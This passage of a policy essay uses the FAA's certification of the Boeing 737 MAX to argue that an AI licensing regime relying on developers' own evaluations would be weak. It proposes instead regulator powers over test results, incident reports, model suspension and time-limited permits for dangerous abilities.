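Boeing had a licence for the MAX, so the crashes are evidence against expecting too much from any licence. In February 2019, between the crashes, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS and found no breach of the rules. The FAA had relied on Boeing's assumptions about pilots and had not seen the test result that contradicted them. An AI regulator that depended on developers' own evaluations would have the same weakness. It would also lack an established test of whether a model is safe in use, comparable to a randomised drug trial. If it issued licences today, it would mostly be certifying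 that developers had followed a procedure.

A regulator could do more good, sooner, with powers that don't require it to predict a model's overall safety. These powers would let it see all of a developer's test results, demand reports on problems in use, and suspend a hosted model or one of its abilities. It could also apply EPA's method to the most dangerous abilities. For example, it might allow a developer to offer unrestricted hacking help to fifty named organisations for 90 days, and require a report before any extension. Project Glasswing was similar, but Anthropic itself chose the organisations, set the terms and decided when to release a model of the same class to everyone else.
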